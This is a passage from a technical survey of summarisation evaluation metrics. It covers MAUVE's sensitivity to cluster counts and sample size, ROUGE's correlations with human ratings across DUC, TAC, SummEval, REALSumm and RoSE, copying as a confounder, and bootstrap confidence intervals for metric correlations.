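*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that adds half a text to each set's count in every cluster, so that no count is zero. If each cluster holds one text, each set has three quarters of its weight in its own clusters and a quarter in the other set's. These are the same proportions as in the two-cluster example, so the score is 0.56 instead of 0.004. Two teams using different versions of MAUVE could therefore report very different scores for the same texts.

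In practice the number of clusters lies between these extremes. The 2021 experiments used 5,000 texts from each source and 500 clusters, or one cluster for every ten texts per source. Two sets from the same source will still differ slightly, because chance puts a few more texts from one set in some clusters. For n texts from each source, the standard large-sample approximation is:

KL(P | R) ≈ (1 − λ)² × k / n

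The average score for two such sets therefore depends on the ratio of clusters to texts. It is about 0.97 with k = n/10 and about 0.89 with k = n/5, so even a perfect imitation of human writing would usually score below 1.

The number of texts determines how much the score varies around that average. For two sets from the same source, about 95% of scores should fall within the ranges below, if the differences between the two sets' cluster counts follow the usual chi-squared distribution.

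| Texts from each source | Clusters | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

These ranges are wide compared with the differences between real systems. In the 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues scored four sizes of GPT-2, each with its best settings. The smallest model scored 0.906 and the largest 0.955. With 100 summaries, the size of the *SummEval* collection, chance alone could produce a gap that large. A thousand summaries would be enough to separate the smallest model from the largest in most samples, but not the largest from the second largest, which scored 0.952.

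### More texts, more clusters

The 2023 paper also gives a mathematical limit on the error. It applies to a related score, the integral summary, which is built from the same divergences but averages them over all mixtures instead of measuring an area:

integral summary = 2 × average over λ of [λ × KL(P | R) + (1 − λ) × KL(Q | R)]

Leaving out a constant and a factor that grows slowly with n, Pillutla and colleagues proved that the expected error is at most of the order of:

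√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The first two terms come from having a limited sample, and they grow with the number of clusters. The 1/k term comes from treating all texts in a cluster as the same, and it shrinks as the number of clusters grows. It also assumes the best possible division into clusters, which k-means may not find.

With k = n/10, the first term is √0.1 = 0.32 however many texts there are, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a larger sample will reduce the error. To make all the terms shrink, k should grow only in proportion to the cube root of n. For 5,000 texts, the cube root is about 17, and the terms become 0.06, 0.003 and 0.06. Because the constant is unknown, 17 isn't a recommended number of clusters, but in theory k should grow far more slowly than one cluster for every ten texts.

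Pillutla and colleagues kept 500 clusters for their own experiments, and the formula need not be read too strictly. It covers the worst case, and their more detailed version gives a smaller error when a few clusters hold most of the texts. For two sets from the same source, the actual error of the integral summary is roughly k/(3n), or 0.03 with the usual ratio. In the 2021 paper, the ranking of the systems hardly changed when the number of clusters varied between 100 and 5,000.

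The scores themselves did change in a test by Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*. They compared up to 25,000 texts from one language model with equal numbers of human texts. When they set the number of clusters to a tenth of the sample size (k = n/10), the MAUVE score fell as the sample grew and had still not stabilised at 5,000 texts. Scores between two sets of human texts were stable at the same ratio, but moved towards 1 when they kept the number of clusters fixed and added texts.

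The fall therefore seems unlikely to be random noise. A larger sample at this ratio also has more clusters, and finer clusters can reveal differences between human and machine text that are lost in coarser ones. A score from 1,000 summaries and 100 clusters doesn't estimate the score from 5,000 summaries and 500 clusters, so systems can be compared only when their scores use the same number of texts and clusters.

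The practical obstacle is getting enough good human-written summaries. Scraped news datasets have enough references, but those references have the defects described earlier. Hiring freelancers to write 5,000 references would cost $20,000 and take at least 1,000 hours at the pay and pace in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

### Agreement with people on web text

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE against human judgement on eight systems, made up of four sizes of GPT-2 that each generated text in two ways. Ancestral sampling draws each token from all the possibilities, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, here those that together make up 90% or 95% of the probability, which avoids most of the strange choices that can make a text incoherent.

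Crowd workers saw the opening of a web page and two continuations of up to 256 tokens. They chose the more human-like, the more interesting and the more sensible one. There were 90 ratings for each pair of systems, and the researchers turned them into a score for each system with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from head-to-head results. They then compared the ranking with MAUVE's using Spearman's correlation, which for eight systems without ties is:

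1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 84

MAUVE's correlation with human ratings was 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.810 for how interesting and 0.857 for how sensible. The best-known alternative, which compares how predictable machine text and human text are to a second language model, reached 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738. There were no human ratings for news articles and stories, so the researchers used the accuracy of a program trained to tell machine text from human text. MAUVE's correlation with that accuracy was 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

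The 2023 paper reports lower correlations of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762 with the same human ratings because Pillutla and colleagues calculated them differently. Generating the texts again with a different random seed changes a system's MAUVE score slightly, so they moved each score up or down by one standard deviation and reported the lowest correlation they could produce. The change in MAUVE's version does not explain the difference, since both versions rank the systems identically.

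The system scores from the 2023 paper make it possible to check this for the human-like ratings:

| GPT-2 size | Sampling | Human score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | nucleus | 15.66 | 0.955 |
| Large | nucleus | 12.55 | 0.952 |
| XL | ancestral | 8.97 | 0.908 |
| Medium | nucleus | −3.43 | 0.936 |
| Large | ancestral | −6.93 | 0.878 |
| Small | nucleus | −15.78 | 0.906 |
| Small | ancestral | −27.52 | 0.655 |
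| Medium | ancestral | −30.77 | 0.446 |

MAUVE ranks two pairs of text generators in the opposite order from people. People found the XL model with ancestral sampling more human-like than the medium model with nucleus sampling, and the large model with ancestral sampling more human-like than the small model with nucleus sampling. In both pairs, MAUVE gave the higher score to the smaller model, which used the more cautious sampling method.

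Four systems are therefore one place out of order, and the correlation is 1 − 4/84 = 0.952, the same as in 2021. Moving the scores by one standard deviation can also swap the two best systems and put the small model with nucleus sampling above the XL model with ancestral sampling. With these changes, the sum of squared differences rises to 12 and the correlation falls to 0.857. The lower figure better indicates what a single run might give.

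Human-written continuations had a human score of 47.25, compared with 15.66 for the best system. Yet that system's MAUVE score was 0.955, close to the 0.97 expected from a perfect imitation. The comparison is imperfect because people saw at most 256 tokens, while MAUVE used texts of up to 1,024. Still, it suggests that differences people notice easily may change MAUVE scores very little near the top of the scale.

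Kornhardt and colleagues repeated the test with newly generated texts and dropped the ratings that workers had completed in 25 seconds or less, leaving 1,698 of 3,240 ratings. MAUVE's worst-case correlations were again 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762. With texts of 256 tokens, the length people had seen, they were 0.881, 0.643 and 0.833.

The same paper proposes an alternative, SOL, which treats the language model's internal state at each token as a point, without grouping the points into clusters. It measures how far the points from one collection would have to move to match the other. To reduce the computation, it projects the points onto many different lines and compares them there, which gives a sliced Wasserstein distance. SOL's estimates stabilized as the sample grew.

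When SOL used the full-length texts and the same language model as MAUVE, its correlations were 0.881, 0.762 and 0.786. With eight systems, swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking can change the correlation by 0.024, so SOL's lead on human-likeness could come from a single swap. Using Dream, a newer and larger language model, raised the correlation for human-likeness to 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE.

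### Clusters, divergences and embeddings

MAUVE's designers credited its success to the divergence curve, which takes both kinds of failure into account. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, argued that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons". In theory, MAUVE compares the probabilities of whole texts. In practice, it compares cluster counts, which leave out part of the difference:

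KL between texts = KL between clusters + average KL within clusters

Since no part of this sum can be negative, the divergence between clusters cannot exceed the divergence between texts, and it may be much smaller. For example, a cluster of summaries about court rulings might contain half of the human summaries and half of the machine's. Even if the people wrote that the court blocked a law and the machine wrote that the court backed it, the cluster adds nothing to the divergence because the two shares are equal.

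Pimentel and colleagues used the eight GPT-2 systems to test how well clusters substitute for texts. They estimated the probability of each machine-generated text from its cluster, then from a simple model of five-word sequences. The word-sequence estimates correlated strongly with the probabilities GPT-2 had assigned, while the cluster estimates correlated negatively with them.

They then calculated five divergences, including MAUVE's, from clusters and from word sequences. All five agreed better with human judgments when calculated from clusters. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's. The choice of divergence evidently mattered much less than whether the histograms counted clusters or word sequences.

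In the 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues replied that clustering isn't essential either. They replaced it with methods based on nearest neighbours, a trained classifier and bell-shaped distributions. With the right settings, each method's lowest correlation with human judgments was at least 0.857. When they calculated MAUVE directly from the models' probabilities, without embeddings, the lowest correlation fell to 0.371. They also found that different divergences ranked the systems identically, which supports half of Pimentel's argument. Together, the two papers suggest that the embedding is the essential part of MAUVE.

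The main question for anyone scoring summaries is therefore what the embedding captures. Pimentel and colleagues found that clusters formed from general web text could predict whether a review was positive or negative, but were poor at predicting an article's topic. Clusters formed from texts that differed mainly in topic did predict it. News summaries may well cluster by topic. Human and machine summaries of the same stories would then fall into the same clusters as long as the machine summaries stayed on topic, even if they were poor.

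The embedding also gives too much weight to the end of a text. Kornhardt and colleagues compared two sizes of a language model called ELF, whose MAUVE scores differed by 0.168. When they removed the last eight tokens from every text, human and machine, the gap shrank to 0.024, although nearly all the writing was unchanged. A summarisation system's MAUVE score could therefore drop sharply if its summaries stop mid-sentence at a length limit, but might barely change if they have a serious mistake in the opening sentence.

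### Summaries attached to the wrong documents

Suppose a system summarises 5,000 articles well, but a software fault then attaches every summary to the wrong article. If MAUVE embeds only the summaries, its score doesn't change, because shuffling them changes neither the embeddings nor the cluster counts. ROUGE would fall sharply, because it compares each summary with the reference for its own article.

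A system could exploit this by giving each article a human summary of another article, chosen at random from the same newspaper. It wouldn't need to read any of the articles, and it should score about 0.97 on MAUVE with the usual settings. A system that wrote its own summaries could not expect to score higher. SOL has the same weakness when it compares only the summaries, because it also measures the distance between two collections.

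An unshuffled collection has the same problem on a smaller scale. Consistency and relevance depend on how a summary relates to its source, but MAUVE does not use the source. It therefore cannot distinguish a false summary from a true one when both are written in ordinary journalistic prose.

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues contrasted open-ended generation with summarisation and translation, tasks in which they said matching references is most important. They left extending MAUVE to those tasks for future work. The 2023 paper repeats the contrast and explains that the opening given to the model in open-ended generation is so short that it hardly restricts what may follow. A news article greatly restricts what its summary may say.

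Researchers could extend MAUVE by embedding each article together with its summary. The 2021 experiments similarly treated the opening and its continuation as one text. With this change, shuffling the summaries would alter the texts, and Pimentel and colleagues found that swapping the first halves of web texts raised the divergence. But an article is usually many times longer than its summary, and one wrong name at the end of a 700-word text seems unlikely to change which of a few hundred clusters the text falls into. Researchers would have to test the method against human ratings before relying on it.

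The correlations with human ratings reported above can't settle such questions. The 2023 paper, Pimentel and colleagues, and Kornhardt and colleagues all reused the ratings that Pillutla and colleagues collected in 2021, so the evidence comes from one group of 214 crowd workers. They judged how eight versions of GPT-2 continued web pages, so the correlations don't directly show how well MAUVE agrees with human ratings of summaries.

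MAUVE can still show whether a large set of summaries, as a whole, resembles human summaries in style and variety, which ROUGE can't. For example, if a new version of a system begins every summary in the same way, a sharp fall in MAUVE could reveal the change even when each summary is acceptable on its own. To interpret the score, a researcher should also split the human summaries in half and compare the two halves, using the same number of texts and clusters as in the system's comparison. The result shows what the system would score if its summaries were indistinguishable from human ones.

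Even then, the value of a high score depends on how good the human summaries are. A system that copied the choppy, bullet-point style of the CNN/DailyMail references could get a higher MAUVE score than one that wrote connected prose.

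## Correlation with human ratings of news summaries

ROUGE gained its reputation in shared tasks, where many teams ran their systems on the same documents and human assessors judged the summaries. Later studies of neural systems have reported correlations with human judgement that range from below zero to nearly 1. Much of this variation is due to differences in which systems the researchers compared and what they asked people to judge.

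### The early shared tasks

Chin-Yew Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Fabbri and colleagues report that in Lin's tests ROUGE correlated better with human judgement when it had several references, but one was enough for it to work. In 2008 the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) replaced DUC. Its systems wrote 100-word summaries of sets of about ten news articles. Assessors scored the content by the Pyramid method and separately rated "responsiveness", meaning how well a summary met a stated need for information.

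ROUGE did well when researchers compared good systems with bad ones. Owczarzak and colleagues (2012) found that ROUGE-2 led to the same conclusion as assessors' scores for 81% of system pairs on responsiveness and 89% on Pyramid scores. Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, ran a similar test on four years of TAC data but kept only the top 30 systems in each task, roughly the better half. ROUGE-2's accuracy fell to 64% on responsiveness and 68% on Pyramid scores.

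Those two figures are less impressive than they look, because the test is whether a metric matches the assessors' scores on which pairs of systems differ significantly, and most pairs did not. The assessors' scores showed a significant difference for only 19% of the pairs on responsiveness and 27% on Pyramid scores, so a metric that always reported "no difference" would have been right 81% and 73% of the time. Rankel and colleagues therefore also calculated a balanced accuracy, which averages how often a metric is right when it reports a difference and how often it is right when it reports none. Guessing would score 50%. ROUGE-2 reached 59% on responsiveness and 64% on Pyramid scores, and no ROUGE variant exceeded 60% and 66%.

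Assessors' scores often failed to confirm the differences that were significant under ROUGE-1, arguably the most widely used variant at the time. They confirmed 24% on responsiveness and 37% on Pyramid scores, so a significant ROUGE-1 gain over a strong rival was more likely to be false than real. Counting a difference only when several variants showed it to be significant was more reliable. In the 2008–2010 data, Pyramid scores confirmed 43% of the differences found with ROUGE-1 alone and 77% of those found with all of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-4 and a variant that matches grammatical relations. But the stricter rule found only 36% of the real differences, compared with 69% for ROUGE-1 alone.

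Many papers skip significance tests and call the system with the higher average score better. By this looser standard, the system with the higher average ROUGE-2 score was also the one assessors preferred in 63% of pairs for responsiveness (Kendall's tau of 0.26) and 69% for Pyramid scores (tau of 0.38).

### Neural systems with similar scores

Later neural systems were trained on scraped news and were better than most TAC entrants. Kryściński and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 13 of these systems. Five people rated each summary for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence.

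With the published reference, ROUGE-1 had almost no Pearson correlation (0.06 to 0.08) with any of the four ratings. Kendall's tau was higher, at 0.27 to 0.29. It was 0.28 to 0.31 for the ten abstractive systems and 0.42 to 0.48 for the three extractive ones. Using up to nine additional references did not raise the correlations.

The evidence that ROUGE works better on copied text is slight. Three systems make only three pairs, and their average ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.34 points of one another on a 100-point scale. All 13 systems scored between 39.5 and 41.6.

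The raters may also have contributed to the low correlations. Kryściński and colleagues wanted the judgement of an average English speaker, not an expert. In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between crowd workers' scores and experts' scores. If Kryściński's raters were similar to those crowd workers, the low correlations may be due more to the ratings than to ROUGE.

Independently of the ratings, the researchers in the same study read 200 summaries from abstractive systems and found factual problems in 60. One article said that Brady Olson, a teacher, tackled a gunman at a high school, but its summary said that Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". An error like this changes very few words, so it can have little effect on ROUGE.

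Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, found that metrics that ranked the DUC and TAC summaries similarly ranked higher-scoring summaries very differently. Modern systems produce summaries in this higher range. Without human ratings of such summaries, nobody could tell which ranking, if any, was right.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, reran Peyrard's experiments and found that metrics also disagree about poor summaries when their scores are close together. They suggested that summaries in a narrow scoring range are hard to rank because they are similar. This would also explain at least part of the TAC result, because keeping only the top 30 systems removes the easy comparisons. The problem is no less serious in practice, since a team with a new system usually wants to know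 whether it beats the best existing one, and the two tend to have similar scores.

### Content units from 25 systems

Peyrard had asked for human judgements of high-scoring summaries, and Bhandari and colleagues supplied some in REALSumm, the dataset used in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. REALSumm covers summaries by 14 abstractive and 11 extractive systems of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, chosen to range from easy to hard. Crowd workers marked which content units from the reference summary each system's summary conveyed.

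The researchers compared eight metrics with these judgements and with the older ones from TAC. On the TAC data, the best were MoverScore, which compares words by their embeddings, and JS-2, which compares how often each pair of words occurs. On the new data, both ranked extractive systems badly, and ROUGE-2 was significantly better than every other metric at ranking abstractive ones. ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgement stayed high even among only the best few abstractive systems, but on the 2009 TAC data it was negative for any group of fewer than 50 top systems.

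So ROUGE can sometimes rank closely matched systems well, but this result held only within one type of system. When Bhandari and colleagues ranked extractive and abstractive systems together and kept only the best, the correlations of all eight metrics fell, in some cases below zero. A likely reason is that copied sentences tend to share more words with the reference than paraphrases do, whereas human raters count a content unit however it is worded. This advantage is about the same for all abstractive systems, so it largely cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when an abstractive system is compared with an extractive one.

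Metrics that scored individual summaries well did not always rank systems well. For extractive summaries, MoverScore had a summary-level correlation of 0.74 but a system-level correlation of 0.05. Such a metric could help choose the best of several summaries of one article, yet be useless for choosing the best system.

ROUGE-2 did much better here than in the study by Kryściński and colleagues, partly because the human task was much closer to what ROUGE measures. The content units came from the reference, and the researchers used the recall version of ROUGE, so the human and ROUGE scores both measure how much of one particular reference a summary covers.

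### Expert ratings in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues compared metrics with expert ratings of the summary itself. They scored systems from 2017 to 2019 on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, with 11 references per article. The table gives the system-level tau for three versions of ROUGE, for CIDEr and, in the last row, for a measure of copying.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
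| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CIDEr | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Copying density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The paper reports 16 systems, but its table of ratings has 17 rows and the correlations fit 17, which make 136 pairs of systems. Guessing would match the experts' order on about 68 pairs. ROUGE-1 matched it on 104 for consistency, 96 for relevance and 85 for coherence. CIDEr matched it on only 55 for consistency, 81 for relevance and 76 for coherence.

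With so few systems, a metric unrelated to the ratings would have a tau between about −0.35 and 0.35 by chance in 95% of such tests. All four of CIDEr's correlations and all four of ROUGE-L's fall in that range, as does ROUGE-1's correlation with coherence. The most direct evidence on CIDEr and summaries therefore gives no sign that it works, though it also doesn't show that CIDEr ranks systems backwards for consistency.

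BERTScore's results in the same study suggest why CIDEr did so poorly on consistency. BERTScore matches words by their embeddings and has a recall and a precision version. The recall version had a tau of 0.66 with consistency, and the precision version −0.19. Both versions used the same summaries, references and matching method, so the difference must come from a summary's unmatched words, which lower precision but not recall. Unmatched words also lower CIDEr, so in this respect it is closer to precision than to recall. BLEU, which is also based on precision, had a tau of 0.07.

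Longer summaries have more room for unmatched words, and in this collection systems that wrote more tended to get higher consistency ratings (tau 0.43). Many of these systems wrote long summaries by copying, which explains the ratings better than length itself does.

### Copying as a confounder

The copying density in the table is the average length of the copied run that each word of a summary belongs to, with new words counting as zero. If a ten-word summary contains eight words copied from the article in one run, its density is 8 × 8 / 10 = 6.4. If the eight words came in two separate runs of four, the density would be (4 × 4 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 3.2.

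Density correlated with the experts' consistency ratings more strongly than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did, even though calculating it requires no reference summary and no fact-checking. Its correlations with coherence and relevance were identical to ROUGE-2's. The share of new word pairs in a summary, which is higher when less text is copied, had a tau of −0.54 with consistency.

Copying from the article can raise both a summary's ROUGE score and its consistency rating. A sentence copied whole almost always agrees with the article, so experts rate it highly for consistency. It also overlaps with the reference, because the reference's writer reused some of the article's words. ROUGE and consistency can therefore rise and fall together across systems even though ROUGE doesn't detect errors. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be strong because most of these models rephrased so little.

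Four of the 17 systems were extractive, including the baseline that copies the first three sentences, and they had the highest consistency ratings, between 4.97 and 4.99 out of 5. Of the 136 possible pairs of systems, 52 contain one extractive and one abstractive system. A program that could only recognise whole copied sentences, and guessed in the remaining 84 pairs, would get an average tau of 52/136 = 0.38 for consistency. The extractive systems had no such advantage in coherence, where their ratings ran from 3.22 to 4.16.

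The difference between extractive and abstractive systems may not fully explain the correlation, since Fabbri and colleagues reported that most metrics had similar correlations when they analysed the two types separately. But abstractive systems of that period also copied heavily from the articles, some much more than others. For the ten abstractive systems in the study by Kryściński and colleagues, ROUGE-4, which counts matching four-word runs, was 6 to 7 against the published references and 30 to 59 against the article's first three sentences. Copying could therefore have driven the correlation among abstractive systems too.

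One system in *SummEval* had been trained to use new phrases rather than copy, and experts gave it the lowest consistency rating of all, 3.27. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.399, the same as the score for copying the first three sentences, which experts rated 4.98 for consistency. Its ROUGE-L score was higher, at 0.373 against 0.361. ROUGE scores alone would not have shown a developer that the new system made far more mistakes.

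The experts may also favour copied text when they rate summaries. Vasilyev and Bohannon (2020), in *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?*, argue that raters lean towards anything that lets them decide quickly, including copied text and material from the top of the article. A copied sentence takes less time and thought to check than a paraphrase.

To see whether raters take such shortcuts, Vasilyev and Bohannon used BLANC, a metric that measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words hidden from the article. When they calculated it only on the few article sentences that the summary helped with most, its correlation with the *SummEval* experts' ratings of coherence, consistency and fluency rose. It rose further when those sentences were adjacent. This is consistent with raters finding the relevant passage and ignoring the rest, but the evidence is indirect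 because nobody observed the experts at work. They treat the higher correlation as a warning, since a metric that ignores most of the article isn't obviously better, even if it agrees more with people.

### The same systems under different questions

RoSE, the collection that Liu and colleagues built for *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, shows most clearly how much depends on what raters are asked. Its test data has content-unit judgements for 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, 500 XSum articles and 500 chat conversations from SamSum. It covers 12 systems for CNN/DailyMail and eight for each of the other two datasets.

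ROUGE correlated well with the share of content units that a summary conveyed. The system-level tau for ROUGE-1 recall was 0.79 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.71 on XSum and 0.93 on the conversations. ROUGE-L, which had done badly in *SummEval*, was the best of the three common versions on CNN/DailyMail, at 0.88. Correlations for individual summaries were lower. For ROUGE-1 they were 0.47, 0.29 and 0.44, in the same order.

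Copying doesn't explain these results, since density had a tau of only 0.15 with the content-unit scores on CNN/DailyMail and a negative correlation on XSum. Length is a more plausible explanation, because a longer summary has room for more of the reference's facts. On CNN/DailyMail, word count alone gave a tau of 0.67.

Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted score, which lowers the result for summaries longer than the reference:

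adjusted score = share of units found × exp ((1 − summary length / reference length) / 2)

A summary 40% longer than its reference keeps exp(−0.2) = 82% of its score. This adjustment was just strong enough to remove the link with length. For the same 12 systems and the same crowd workers' marks, it lowered tau for ROUGE-1 recall from 0.79 to 0.27 and raised tau for ROUGE-1 F1, the version that papers usually report, from 0.15 to 0.79. ROUGE-1's agreement with people therefore depended on a choice about length that many papers don't mention.

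For 100 of the CNN/DailyMail articles, people also rated the summaries from 1 to 5, either against the article or for similarity to the reference. The table gives the system-level tau for the 12 systems.

| Score | Rated against the article | Rated for similarity to the reference | Content units, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.67 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | −0.52 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
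| ROUGE-1 F1 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.73 | −0.47 | −0.18 |

Length accounts for much of this pattern. The references averaged 55 words, and every system produced longer summaries, up to 78 words. Extra words can raise recall but usually lower precision. People who judged summaries against the article tended to rate longer ones higher, which matches recall, while people who judged similarity to the reference rated them lower, which matches precision and F1.

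Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a reference-based metric against reference-based human judgements, so that a poor reference doesn't count against the metric. This is a fair way to test whether ROUGE can replace a person who compares two texts, and for these systems it largely can. But the test assumes that the reference is good. The references here are scraped bullet points, and someone who reads a summary instead of the article doesn't care how closely it matches them.

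The ratings against the article aren't a sound alternative either, because they closely tracked the ratings of people who had never seen it. The −0.21 in the table may therefore reflect a preference for longer summaries more than ROUGE's reliability. A better test would need raters who carefully judge whether each summary covers the article's important points and who don't simply prefer more text.

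RoSE also includes early attempts to use a language model as the judge. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much of the reference each summary covered. On CNN/DailyMail, its answers correlated with the content-unit scores at a system-level tau of 0.78, about the same as ROUGE-1 recall. For individual summaries, its tau was 0.27, well below ROUGE-1's 0.47. The test used a 2023 model and a single prompt, so it doesn't show how current LLM judges would compare.

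### Older systems and language models

Every system behind the correlations above predates today's language models. Most were trained to imitate reference summaries from the same dataset used to test them, so they shared the references' style and choice of content. Differences in overlap could therefore reflect how well each system had learned the task. A general language model instructed to summarise an article won't necessarily follow the style or content choices of CNN's editors.

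Liu and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3 with BRIO, a system trained on CNN/DailyMail. Raters who judged the summaries against the article scored GPT-3 higher than BRIO (3.76 versus 3.49 out of 5), but those who judged similarity to the reference scored it lower (2.74 versus 3.07). GPT-3's summaries conveyed 27% of the reference's content units, compared with 43% for BRIO's.

One article was about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. The reference summary included the collision, the lack of a penalty for Chelsea, and Didier Drogba replacing Oscar at half-time. GPT-3's summary also included the collision and the lack of a penalty, but omitted Ospina's name and the substitution. It added that television pundits thought the referee should have given a penalty. BRIO's summary conveyed 77% of the reference's units and GPT-3's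 conveyed 33%, but people who rated the summaries against the article gave GPT-3's 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. The pundits' opinion was reasonable to include, but it couldn't raise GPT-3's unit score because it wasn't in the reference.

### Indirect evidence on NIST and MAUVE

*SummEval*, REALSumm and RoSE contain no results for NIST or MAUVE. NIST's strong record comes from machine translation, including the correlations of about 0.99 that Doddington found with six systems. That is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the two tasks have different goals. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) says that a translation should contain all the information in the source, whereas a summary should represent the most important parts concisely. Two good summarisers, unlike two good translators, may therefore choose different content as well as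 different words, and NIST's weights can't correct for differences in content.

NIST is a modification of BLEU, so BLEU's results are a closer guide, but they are mixed for summaries. Kryściński and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham in which BLEU correlated strongly with human assessments of DUC summaries. In *SummEval*, BLEU's tau was 0.12 for coherence, 0.07 for consistency, 0.33 for fluency and 0.22 for relevance. In RoSE, its tau was 0.53 with ratings of similarity to the reference and −0.33 with ratings against the article. NIST may well follow the same pattern, but it gives rarer n-grams more weight, which could raise or lower its correlations.

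Researchers could test NIST directly without collecting new ratings, by running it on the *SummEval* summaries with the existing 11 references per article and correlating the results with the experts' scores. A hundred summaries per system are too few for MAUVE, but Fabbri and colleagues also released the systems' summaries for the rest of the CNN/DailyMail test set, which has 11,490 articles. Researchers could use these to calculate MAUVE with 5,000 texts per source, as its designers did, and compare its ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking.

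## Resampling studies: small test sets and closely matched systems

The correlations for SummEval and REALSumm come from 100 news articles each. With a different 100 articles, the metric's averages and the raters' averages would both have changed slightly, and some systems would have ranked differently. Collecting a second set of ratings would be expensive, but researchers can estimate how much the correlations would change by repeatedly drawing new samples from the articles they already have.

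### The bootstrap

Statisticians call this method the bootstrap. If system A's ROUGE-1 score minus system B's is +4, +2, +1, −1 and −3 points on five articles, A leads by 0.6 on average. The bootstrap draws a sample of five articles at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can come up more than once and others not at all. One sample might contain the first article once and the third and fifth twice each, which makes the average 0. Another might contain the second article twice and leave out the fifth, which makes it 1.6. After a thousand samples, the method discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages, and the range of the rest is a 95% confidence interval. Here it would run from below −1 to above 2, so these five articles can't show which system scores higher.

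The same method works for a metric's correlation with human scores. Steen's *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization* describes a version that Daniel Deutsch, Rotem Dror and Dan Roth proposed in 2021. It repeatedly draws a new set of documents and a new set of systems, collects the human and metric scores for every combination, and calculates the correlation. Drawing whole documents and whole systems matters because summaries of the same article, or by the same system, tend to have similar scores. Treating each summary as independent evidence would make the confidence interval too narrow.

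Researchers can also redraw only the documents to see whether the result would hold for the same systems on other articles. They can redraw the systems to see whether the metric would do as well on untested ones.

### A hundred articles or the whole test set

The intervals are wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation with the relevance ratings in *SummEval*. ROUGE-2 would put slightly fewer than half of the pairs of systems in the same order as people at the bottom of that range, and 92% at the top.

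Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, because a metric can score summaries of all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set, and researchers normally use the full set when they publish ROUGE scores. Deutsch and colleagues drew pairs of samples, ranked the systems on each sample and compared the rankings. With 100 articles, the rankings typically agreed at a tau of 0.6 to 0.8, meaning 10% to 20% of the pairs of systems changed order. With samples as large as the full test set, the rankings agreed almost perfectly.

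The human rankings are less stable than a full-size metric ranking. Two samples of 100 rated articles produced human rankings that agreed at 0.8 to 0.85 at best, and the improvement from adding articles was already levelling off. Deutsch and colleagues think training raters better would be more practical than collecting many more ratings.

Scoring the systems on every article narrowed the intervals for the correlations by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm when the researchers resampled only the articles. When they resampled only the systems, the intervals narrowed by 1% and 6%, so extra articles can't make up for having just 16 or 25 systems.

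### Systems with similar scores

A stable ranking is useful only if it agrees with human judgments on the comparisons researchers make. To measure the typical score gap in these comparisons, Deutsch and colleagues collected 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that reported ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail. On average, the best system in each paper beat the next best by 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was below half a point in 12 of the papers.

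They then recalculated ROUGE-1's correlation with people using only pairs of systems that were within half a point of each other.

| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points | 0.08 | 0.0 |

The spread of ROUGE scores among the REALSumm systems helps explain the drop. The systems fall into a low, a middle and a high group, about five points apart, plus one outlier. Much of a metric's correlation comes from ranking systems in the high group above those in the low group. Other metrics also did worse on close pairs. BERTScore's correlation on *SummEval* fell from 0.77 to 0.42 when only the closest 20% of pairs were included.

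Deutsch and colleagues call these figures their best estimates and warn against firm conclusions, because there are few close pairs. In *SummEval*, only about 24 of the 120 pairs (20%) fall within half a point. A tau of 0.08 corresponds to ranking 13 of those pairs correctly and 11 wrongly. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, a sample this small would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.5. The *SummEval* figure alone is therefore only weak evidence that close pairs are harder. The case is stronger because the same decline appears in both datasets and for several metrics.

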